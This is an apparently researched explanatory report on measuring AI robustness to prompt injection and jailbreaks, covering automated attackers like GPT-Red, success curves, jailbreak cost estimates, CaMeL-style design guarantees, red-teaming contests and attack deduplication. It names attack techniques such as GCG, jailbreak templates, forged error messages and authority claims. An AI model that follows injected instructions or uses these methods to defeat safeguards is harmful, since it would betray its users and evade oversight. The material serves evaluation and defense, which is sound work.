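After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These tests use environments that OpenAI kept out of training, but GPT-Red also generated the training attacks.

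Training against GPT-Red may have taught Sol to ignore any instruction from someone without the authority to give it, or only to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses. Sol's score against GPT-Red would be the same in either case.

Sol also has an advantage because it learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red's training ended before it could learn from Sol. GPT-Red can still try an attack on Sol and revise it, but its general approach comes from practice against models up to GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. A test during one of those dips would have made the defender look more robust than a test a little later. The 0.05% could come from a similar dip, and only training GPT-Red further would show whether it does.

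OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 changed more of the conditions, and the results vary enormously.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | What differed from training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | Environments | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the copy of the 2025 contest | Scenarios | Under 4% |
| Held-out indirect injections | Stronger attacks, other datasets or a whole new domain | From 11% to just under 50% |
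| Human attacks from 2025, replayed | Attackers | 0% |
| IPI benchmark (Sol) | Attackers and scenarios | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

For the third row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also withheld one dataset from each domain and all of the coding agent tasks. Even allowing for some mislabeled items, a model that had fully learned to ignore unauthorized instructions should do better than this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same contrast in an August update to OpenAI's system card, where attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat.

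Some of the evidence supports general robustness. During training, GPT-5.6 became more robust to attacks held out of that training, and the contest scenarios were also new to it. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. The perfect score on the old human attacks is weaker evidence, because those attacks were a fixed set written for earlier models.

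The result from outside OpenAI is less encouraging, since Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on IPI. This suggests that the finished version of GPT-Red added little protection against these particular attacks, even though OpenAI measured clear progress from each model to the next in its own exercise. It doesn't show that such training is useless, because OpenAI had already used precursors of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5.

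There are less damaging explanations. IPI covers coding agents, which OpenAI deliberately left out of this training, and agents that work through a computer screen, where GPT-Red had less training. Sol may have improved in some settings but not others, which the benchmark averages together. Anthropic, a competitor, helped build the benchmark and ran the comparison, but it tested both OpenAI models the same way.

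**A new attacker.** The most direct way to find out what Sol has learned is to build another attacker, preferably from a different base model and in a different laboratory, and train it against Sol. The testers should run it on GPT-5.5 too, with the same budget. Suppose GPT-Red's success rate had fallen from 5% on the old model to 0.05% on the new one. If the new attacker's rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, most of the improvement would be general. If it fell only from 5% to 4%, Sol would mainly have learned to resist GPT-Red. (These figures are invented, apart from the 0.05%.)

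Human attackers would need to attack Sol itself and see its replies, because replaying their old attacks is only another fixed test. A contest would be most useful if it allowed long conversations and images, where GPT-Red is weakest.

**New environments.** A different email inbox isn't much of a change if the model has trained on thousands of inboxes. Coding agents were a new kind of environment for this part of GPT-5.6's training, so the coding result is more informative than another email test. Testers should also keep the attacker the same when they change the environment. If both change at once, as they did on IPI, testers can't tell which change caused a high success rate.

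For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI used regression tests to check that known jailbreaks still failed, and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest internal attackers. Updating the attackers deals with part of the problem, but attackers from one company may share the same blind spots, particularly if each new one is built from the last.

### When an adaptive test becomes a fixed one

Whether a test is adaptive depends on both the attacker and the model it attacks. A tool can be adaptive against one model and nearly fixed against the next, and testers may keep calling it adaptive long after it has stopped adapting.

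An adaptive test can saturate if its attacker is never updated. AutoAttack uses the same algorithms every time, but it remains informative about image classifiers because it computes new images from each classifier's own gradients. An attacker built from a language model searches less thoroughly, since it tries only the kinds of attack its language model generates. Once a new target model resists all of those, feedback no longer helps the attacker, and running it again is much like rerunning a fixed list of attacks.

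Frozen scenarios have a similar effect even if the attacker improves. A new version of Shade would still have the same 40 goals in the coding test, and developers can fix the weaknesses those goals reveal without fixing others. In the computer use test, all 15 or so successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario. If the next model also resisted attacks in that scenario, it would get a perfect score, and the test couldn't measure any further progress. The browser test has already reached that point for products with the strongest safeguards, where no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5.

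A perfect score on an adaptive test may not last when the test changes. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. By July, attacks had succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the later Opus 4.8. The newer test was probably harder, though the newer model may instead have been less robust.

An adaptive test probably saturates fastest when a model is trained against the same attacker that later tests it. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which leaves little room for a successor to improve. If the next model failed on 0.01%, a tester who made 10,000 attempts on each would expect five successes against Sol and one against its successor, too few to tell the models apart reliably.

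A developer can check whether an attacker is outdated by training it further against the new model. If its success rate soon climbs from 0.05% to 10%, the earlier rate mostly measured how outdated the attacker was. If the rate stays near zero after extensive training in varied environments, the model has withstood an attacker trained specifically against it.

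## What can be reported in place of a single success rate?

A low attack success rate can mean that a system is robust, but also that the attacker was outdated or had few attempts, or that the setting was easy to defend. To help readers tell these apart, testers can report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, how it differs between settings, how much a working attack costs and how reliably that attack works. For some agents, developers can also prove that certain attacks will fail.

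### Success as a curve over attempts

A success curve gives the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within k attempts, for every k up to the test's limit. Two systems with the same success rate per attempt can have very different curves. In an invented example, each attempt on system A has a 1% chance of success in every scenario. Each attempt on system B has a 10% chance in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, so its average is also 1%.

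| Attempts allowed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

A developer could protect system A by limiting the number of attempts. For system B, finding and repairing the weak scenarios would be better.

The curve averages over scenarios, but attackers can often choose which scenario to attack. Someone who knows a weak scenario on system B has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts. On system A, reaching that chance would take 69 attempts in any scenario. System B looks much safer on the curve at 100 attempts, but it is easier to attack for someone who knows a weak scenario.

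When attempts are independent, a tester can calculate the curve from a log. If c of n attempts on a scenario succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 9.8%. The tester averages these estimates over all scenarios. The formula can't extend the curve beyond the n attempts in the log, and it doesn't apply to adaptive attacks. For those, the tester has to repeat the whole search several times and record when each run first succeeds.

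Grading errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives. Suppose no attack works, but the grader counts 1% of failures as successes. If its errors are independent, the recorded curve will match system A's and reach 63% at 100 attempts. Testers can guard against this by checking at least one recorded success in each scenario by hand.

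Published results often give only one point on the curve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks each of 54 models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance is 1.4% on requests for help with chemical weapons. The chance of a break within 50 independent attempts could be anywhere from 1.4%, if a few requests always succeed and the others never do, to 51%, if all requests are equally likely to succeed.

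### Results by setting

The same model can do very well in one setting and badly in another. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports these success rates for prompt injections, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Web browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |
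| Computer use through the screen | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |

With safeguards on, the computer-use rates fell to 9.7% and 57.1%. An average over the three settings would not help either a company building a coding agent or one that wants an agent to operate office software through the screen.

The attackers also differed, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic used Gray Swan's Shade tool for both coding and computer use, but an earlier version of the computer-use attacker had stopped succeeding against Opus 4.5, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger one. The old attacker had a 0% success rate within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, while the new one had a 78.6% success rate. Reports should therefore name the attacker and its version with each setting's result.

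The 78.6% is also imprecise. All the success rates after 200 attempts in the computer-use test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios and the attacker succeeded in 11. If so, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 95%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the attacker was optimized against Claude and the test scenarios were simplified so that the agent could always find the injection.

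Attack success rates can also depend on how much reasoning the model uses. On the ART benchmark, attackers succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.8% without it. Anthropic couldn't explain this result because it had no access to the scenarios. In the computer-use test, extended reasoning instead lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 85.7% to 78.6%.

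News reports tend to omit these distinctions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That result is for the model with Anthropic's safeguards, and a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 may not have them.

Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish success rates by attack family with every release, and pair results for single messages with results for longer conversations. They also recommend reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. That threshold is too high for the most robust models. A rise from 0.5% to 10% wouldn't trigger a review, even though attacks would succeed 20 times as often.

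### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A success rate doesn't show how much money or work an attacker needs. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models in July 2026 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

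The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain.

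| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Real attackers may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also model someone who stops at the first success:

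cost ≈ price per request × combinations tried × requests per combination

Suppose a request costs 5 cents and one combination in 50 works. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, then tries the most promising 5% on 95 more. This averages 12.75 requests per combination, so finding a jailbreak takes about 640 requests, or $32. The researchers raise the estimate if the working combinations are near copies of one another, because the attacker is then looking for one weakness instead of many.

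By this method, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumed strategy, but the models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried.

These ranges leave out biology, where no combination met the 75% standard on any of the four models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 obtained harmful information in every domain. The technical results support a narrower claim, because a jailbreak counted if it met the standard in just one domain.

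The $14,000 lower bound comes from the same reasoning as the upper bound after zero successes, so it depends on how many combinations the researchers tried. It is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't be used to tell which of these is hardest to break. The true cost could be far higher. The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target, and a cleverer method might find a jailbreak for less.

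**Errors by the grader.** The automated grader missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be real jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every combination, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to meet the standard of a recorded 75%. In biology it missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be recorded at only about 67%. The share missed probably varies between combinations, since ten of them met the standard in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the zeros in biology are weak evidence. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol in other domains are more credible, partly because people who checked 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no jailbreaks that the grader had missed.

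**Skill and tools.** The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random, which needs little skill. The expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok as random ones and 26 times as likely on Gemini, so an expert would spend less on requests. But the estimates don't include the value of an expert's time.

Evaluators can report how long experts take to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies also says that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. These figures are easy to understand, but a different team of experts could be much faster or slower.

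**Shared attacks.** The $58 is the cost of finding the jailbreak. If the finder publishes it, later users pay only for the request, which costs close to nothing. Publication also alerts the developer, and developers tend to block widely shared prompts, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public methods instead of copying them. Because the low cost lasts only until the developer responds, a report should include how quickly the developer usually does so.

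The cost of a jailbreak also means little without some idea of what the attacker gains. A $500 jailbreak that gives expert help with a weapon is far more serious than a $5 one that produces rude jokes. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale that grades jailbreaks by their scope, how easy they are to deploy and the capability an attacker gains.

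### Counting computation instead of queries

Prices change, and attacks on downloadable models have no price per request. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures an attacker's effort by the number of arithmetic operations the attack uses. Running a model once takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 tokens, that is about 1.4 trillion operations.

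One step of GCG, the gradient attack that R2D2 was trained to resist, tests 128 candidate texts and calculates a gradient. The step takes about 131 times as many operations as running the model once on the same text. Counting attempts gives this step the same weight as pasting a request into a ready-made template.

The researchers gave each attack up to ten steps per request and plotted the share of requests broken against the average computation used. They call this a risk-compute curve. One way to summarize it is the computation needed to break half of the requests:

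| Target model | Attack | Trillions of operations to break half | Broken within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GCG | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GCG | 399.7 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | GCG | Never reached | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | GCG | 189.0 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Templates | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Templates | 24.5 | 83% |

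GCG needed 20 times the resources against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, while templates needed less than three times as much. An attacker would use templates, so the resources needed for the easiest successful attack matter more than the average across attacks.

SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, resisted templates slightly better than the original model but was easier to break with GCG, perhaps because its training used attacks in ordinary language. Against a third attack, in which a language model rewrites the request, the original model was more robust at low levels of computation and SafeRL at higher ones. Which model looked better would therefore have depended on how much computation the tester chose to use.

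Reusing attacks across models can also reduce the computation an attacker needs. GCG attacks optimized on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests when run on Qwen3-8B. The success rate then leveled off, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

The attacks took very little compute in absolute terms. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The study used small open models and no attacks adapted to a defense, so its results are little guide to how much compute it would take to break the strongest models. The summary measure would also need changing for such models. If attacks never break half of the requests, the compute needed to reach that threshold is infinite for every model, and a threshold of 1% or 5% would be more informative.

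### Attacks that work once and attacks that keep working

Testers usually count an attack as successful if it works once, but some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never work again. If an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, a paper could report its success rate as 99.9% by requiring at least one success, or as 0.1% by requiring all ten attempts to succeed.

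Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak only if a grader judges it successful several times in a row. They tested four published attacks on five open models, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten successful verdicts instead of one. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

Much of the drop in the success rate came from randomness in the verdicts of the language models used as graders, rather than from unreliable jailbreaks. When the researchers removed that randomness, requiring ten verdicts gave the same rate as requiring one. The test set also had only ten prompts, so a change in one prompt's result shifted the rate by ten points.

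To measure an attack's reliability, a tester should generate a new answer each time and grade all the answers with a consistent grader. Jain and colleagues came closer to this when they replayed attacks on the same model, and about two-thirds worked again. Some decline is normal, because testers save the attacks that worked, and some of those worked by luck.

How much reliability matters depends on the attack. Someone who wants a single harmful answer can keep asking, so the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success. Someone who needs help with every stage of a long project needs a method that works repeatedly, which is why FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests. For an injection on a public web page, the rate per attempt matters most, because even one that works 1% of the time would hijack about 1,000 of 100,000 agents that read the page.

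### Guarantees by design

All these measures depend on which attacks the testers tried. A developer can avoid that limitation for some attacks by restricting what an agent can do, regardless of the text it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that careful design may keep an agent secure even if its language model remains vulnerable.

One such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the design works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the information the plan needs, but it can't use tools or instruct the first model. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan.

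In the calendar example from the start, CaMeL's plan would be to find the event, extract the names and show them to the user. The planted instruction to email a stranger might completely corrupt the second model's output, but the plan has no step for sending an email, so none is sent.

A fixed plan isn't enough when the user does want to send something. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in a meeting note, and an attacker has changed that address. The plan is correct, but the report would go to the attacker. CaMeL therefore tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a set of rules and allows or blocks the call. Here the rules could block the email because the attacker isn't allowed to read the report.

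Such a rule can guarantee a zero, whereas after a zero in a test the next attack might still work. If the plan contains no email step and the interpreter works correctly, no planted text can add one, however many times the attacker tries, so there is no need to estimate a success rate for that outcome.

The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and it has several gaps:

- **False information.** A planted text can still make the second model extract the wrong names, so the user gets a false answer even though the agent took no forbidden action.
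- **Permissive rules.** If the rules allow the agent to send a report to anyone in the company, an attacker may still be able to redirect it to the wrong colleague.
- **The user's request.** CaMeL treats this as trusted. It doesn't stop a user from attempting a jailbreak, and it may not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request.
- **Faulty software.** The proof assumes that the interpreter, tags and rules work as intended. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that plans use a restricted form of Python, whose features make it hard to verify in advance how information will flow.

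Some tasks also don't fit a fixed plan. If the user asks an agent to read an email and do whatever it requests, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the untrusted text. A developer who reports a guarantee should therefore state both the rules and how many ordinary tasks the agent can complete under them.

Rules outside the model don't always reduce the attack success rate to zero. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites results in which Progent, a system that limits an agent's use of tools, reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. Testing such systems is still useful because it can reveal mistakes in the rules or the software, and even one success by a supposedly impossible attack would prove that something is wrong.

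### A model results statement

For a defense without such a guarantee, a developer can make a near-zero result much more useful by adding a few details, as in this invented statement about an office agent with a prompt injection filter.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 of the agent, with the filter on and default settings |
| Threat model | The attacker controls one email or document, knows how the filter works and wants the agent to send private data to an outsider |
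| Budget | 10 attempts per scenario in the fixed test and up to 200 in the adaptive test |
| Unit of counting | A scenario is broken if any attempt succeeds; the fixed test broke 1 of 300 scenarios, with 1 success in 3,000 attempts |
| Interval | 0.01% to 1.8% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence |
| Grader error | The grader recognized 92 of 100 known successes, which raises the upper limit to about 2.0% |
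| Held-out status | 100 of the 300 scenarios used attack families that played no part in building, tuning or selecting the filter; the one success was among these |
| Adaptive attempts | A search that saw the agent's replies broke 4 of 50 scenarios (8%, with an interval of 2% to 19%) |
| Ordinary tasks | The agent completed 172 of 200 with the filter on and 178 with it off; with the filter on and attacks present, it completed 165 |

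The developer could truthfully advertise a success rate of 0.03%, since one of 3,000 attempts succeeded. But for new kinds of attack, the relevant result from the fixed test is one broken scenario in 100, with an interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. An attacker who can adapt would succeed more often than the fixed test did.

Results on ordinary tasks need their own row. A combined index like the one from Artificial Analysis is convenient for ranking models, but a company choosing a defense would need separate results for security and useful work, since it may weigh them differently than the index does.

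An announcement with room for only one sentence could say that fixed attacks broke 1 of 300 scenarios within 10 attempts and adaptive attacks broke 4 of 50 within 200 attempts.

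## How are attack collections kept fresh?

A test result describes a system at one moment. Developers then fix the weaknesses the test revealed and attackers try other methods, so testers keep needing new attacks. They get these from public contests, published research and automated attackers, and they can make a collection last longer by keeping it secret. When testers replace attacks, scores on the new collection aren't directly comparable with scores on the old one.

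### Contests and bug bounties

Before agents became common, researchers were already collecting test items through repeated attacks on current models. On Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, people wrote sentences that a language model would misread but another person would understand. Researchers could train a better model on those sentences and start another round against it. The early tasks were ordinary ones, such as answering questions and recognizing hate speech. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, took over the platform in 2022 and used it for other data-focused contests. In one, volunteers looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures.

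Gray Swan's contests apply the same idea to security. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest behind the ART benchmark, in which people attacked 22 models, some of them unreleased, between March 8 and April 6, 2025. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe followed later that year, and its organizers planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. They have run it more often than planned, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026.

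In the late 2025 contest, each participant chose a scenario and a model, with the models shown under random names. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. They could write an injection, watch the agent respond, and revise the injection as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. They asked for a verdict on about a quarter of their attempts, and about 13% of those attacks passed.

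Most scenarios used two graders. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as hiding the attack from the user. The organizers set the passing threshold at 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on this data.

To turn these successes into a benchmark, the organizers removed exact duplicates, sampled the 2,679 attacks and ran each one once on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Many attacks failed on the model they had originally worked on, although for each Claude and GPT model, at least half of the attacks that had originally succeeded worked again. Running each candidate several times before adding it to the benchmark would identify the ones that had succeeded by luck.

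The prizes came to about $5 per successful attack, or $15 per benchmark item, not counting staff and computing. Attacks on the strongest models are more expensive to find than that average suggests. About 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 produced only 44 items, while 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 344. The prize money has also grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the October 2026 contest offered $300,000, with new scenarios each week.

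Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test AI systems by attacking them, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers beginner challenges and training certificates to bring in new people.

A contest with hundreds of participants may still depend on a few dozen of them. In the late 2025 contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the resulting attacks largely reflect their habits. But Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest closed, which suggests that participants had not run out of working attacks.

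The October contest was also a bug bounty. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it ran for three weeks and targeted production agent harnesses, the software that companies build around a model to turn it into an agent. Kahn reports that models on Gray Swan's public platform have guardrails. The company also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without guardrails, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

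In the late 2025 contest, by contrast, the organizers asked developers to turn off their filters. A collection that mixes attacks from both kinds of contest should record where each came from. A product's filter may block an attack that works on an unfiltered model, so a blocked attack doesn't show that the product's model would have resisted it.

### Private test items

Gray Swan publishes results from its own benchmarks on the Frontier Hazard Tracker but keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company has run 19 public contests since September 2024, which supply attacks for its tests.

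Keeping test items private prevents outsiders from checking for mislabeled items, lenient grading or near copies of the same attack. This matters more when the tester has an interest in the result. The December 2 change log for Gray Swan's tracker lists results on version 2.0 of its indirect prompt injection benchmark for a model labeled "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Judging by the label, Gray Swan was scoring a system it had helped to build. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and invites people to report errors, but readers still can't inspect the items.

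Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the argument applies equally to a private set of attacks. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors. The company has instead started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

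Testers can make several compromises of this kind with attack collections. Dziemian and colleagues gave the complete contest data to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, so two government bodies can check it. They published their testing software without the attacks, so anyone can examine the scenarios and graders using their own attacks. They also offer to run the full benchmark on request. A tester could also publish a digital fingerprint of each item when freezing the set, then release the items after retiring it. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the items, but only after the release.

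Secret attacks also become less secret with use, because testing a proprietary model usually requires sending them to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the tester may have no way to verify that the developer complies.

A developer can learn about the attacks in a private test set from scores alone. Suppose the set contains 400 attacks, and the developer can submit an agent any number of times but sees only how many attacks succeeded. On the first submission, 12 succeed. The developer adds a rule that blocks every email mentioning an invoice, and the number falls to 7, so five of the successful attacks must have mentioned invoices. A rule about password resets changes nothing, so the developer drops it. After a few dozen submissions, the developer could have a set of narrow rules that stops all 12 attacks but does little against new ones.

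Choosing among many versions by their private scores has the same effect more slowly, even without any intent to cheat.

Testers can limit the number of submissions, round the scores, or hold back a second private set and use it only once, on the finished system. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed another safeguard, the Ladder, for machine learning competitions in 2015. It changes a contestant's published score only when a new submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, so the contestant learns much less from each attempt.

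### Importing published attacks

Researchers publish new jailbreaks faster than testers can add them to a suite by hand. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, automate the work with a system that turns a research paper into a program that runs the paper's attack. The system works in four steps:

1. A planning model reads the paper, along with the official code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification.
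2. A coding model turns the specification into a module that fits a shared software library.
3. An auditing model compares the module with the specification line by line and returns it for correction until nothing is missing or the system reaches its limit on revisions.
4. The system runs the module under conditions as close as possible to the paper's, including the same target model and grader, and compares the two success rates.

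Reproducing an attack takes 28 minutes on average. The researchers reproduced 30 attacks, eight of them from the text of the paper alone. The mean difference between the reproduced and reported success rates was only +0.26 percentage points.

That figure overstates how exact the copies are, because rates that were too high cancel those that were too low. The average absolute difference was 5.7 percentage points. One attack fell from a reported 72% to 56%, while another rose from 68% to 88%, partly because the copy retried more reliably. The past-tense attack reached 83.9%, close to the 88% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported.

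The repair procedure also raises the mean difference between the modules' success rates and the papers'. If a module's rate is more than ten points below the paper's, a second coding agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it, but there is no such repair when the rate is too high. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this step reduced the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall mean difference would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. That is still a small error, but the mean is so close to zero partly because the procedure corrects only shortfalls.

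Copies of complicated attacks work much better when they are made with the official code. Fang and colleagues reproduced five such attacks and got an average success rate of 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported 77.0%. An imported attack that fails on a new model may therefore just be a poor copy. The matched test helps guard against this by showing whether the copy works on the model the original attack succeeded against.

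Once the attacks run in the same software, testers can compare them directly. The researchers ran all 30 on ten models, using the same requests and the same grader:

| Model | Average success rate | Attacks that never worked | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 6 of 30 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 15 of 30 | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B would have scored perfectly on a suite containing only the 15 attacks that never worked on it, even though another published attack succeeds against the model most of the time.

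Six of the 30 attacks revise their prompts using the target's replies. These should stay informative longer than stored prompts, for the same reason that AutoAttack has lasted. But the harmful requests come from AdvBench, which contains many near copies, so even new attack methods are tested on an old set of requests. The system also covers only text jailbreaks and can import only published attacks. Developers read the same papers and may have trained against an attack before it enters the suite.

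Fang and colleagues report that authors can now submit attacks to a public leaderboard. The researchers plan to add versioned releases with regression tests to keep results comparable over time. They also want better protection against papers or code containing prompt injections aimed at the models that import them.

### Generated attacks and near copies

Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can write far more new attacks than people can, but they may keep repeating one technique, as the PIPETTE study found. Contest participants do this too. Before adding a batch of attacks to a collection, a tester therefore needs to know how many different attacks the batch contains.

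Exact copies of an attack are easy to remove. Dziemian and colleagues calculated a short fingerprint, called an MD5 hash, for each attack and deleted any that had the same hash as another attack on the same model and scenario. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so this method misses near copies.

To find groups of similar attacks, the researchers converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. They measured how closely each pair of lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical, and linked attacks that scored above 0.8. The largest group of linked attacks that worked across several scenarios contained 63, with an average similarity of 0.92. One participant wrote all 63, using a single template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

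If a tester put all 63 attacks built from one template into a suite of 300, that template would determine about a fifth of the score. A developer could then make the model appear much more robust by training it to recognize the template. The 63 attacks would also tend to succeed or fail together, so a confidence interval that treated all 300 as independent would be too narrow.

Two attacks on the same scenario may get a high similarity score because they name the same account or file, even if they use different techniques. Linking similar attacks can also put two very different ones, A and C, in the same group because each resembles a third, B. Removing names and other details of the goal before comparing the texts helps with the first problem, and checking large groups by hand helps with both.

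Two attacks can use the same technique with almost no words in common. To group attacks by technique, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label each submission with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A program sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and language models summarized the clusters and reduced them to a short list. After checking the list by hand, the researchers settled on 27 strategies, such as forged error messages and claims of authority.

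The average attempt used about four of these strategies, so the groups overlap. A tester who wants to withhold one technique completely has to remove every attack that uses it, even in a minor way.

With each attack assigned to its main technique, a tester can summarize the variety of a batch in one number:

effective number of techniques = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

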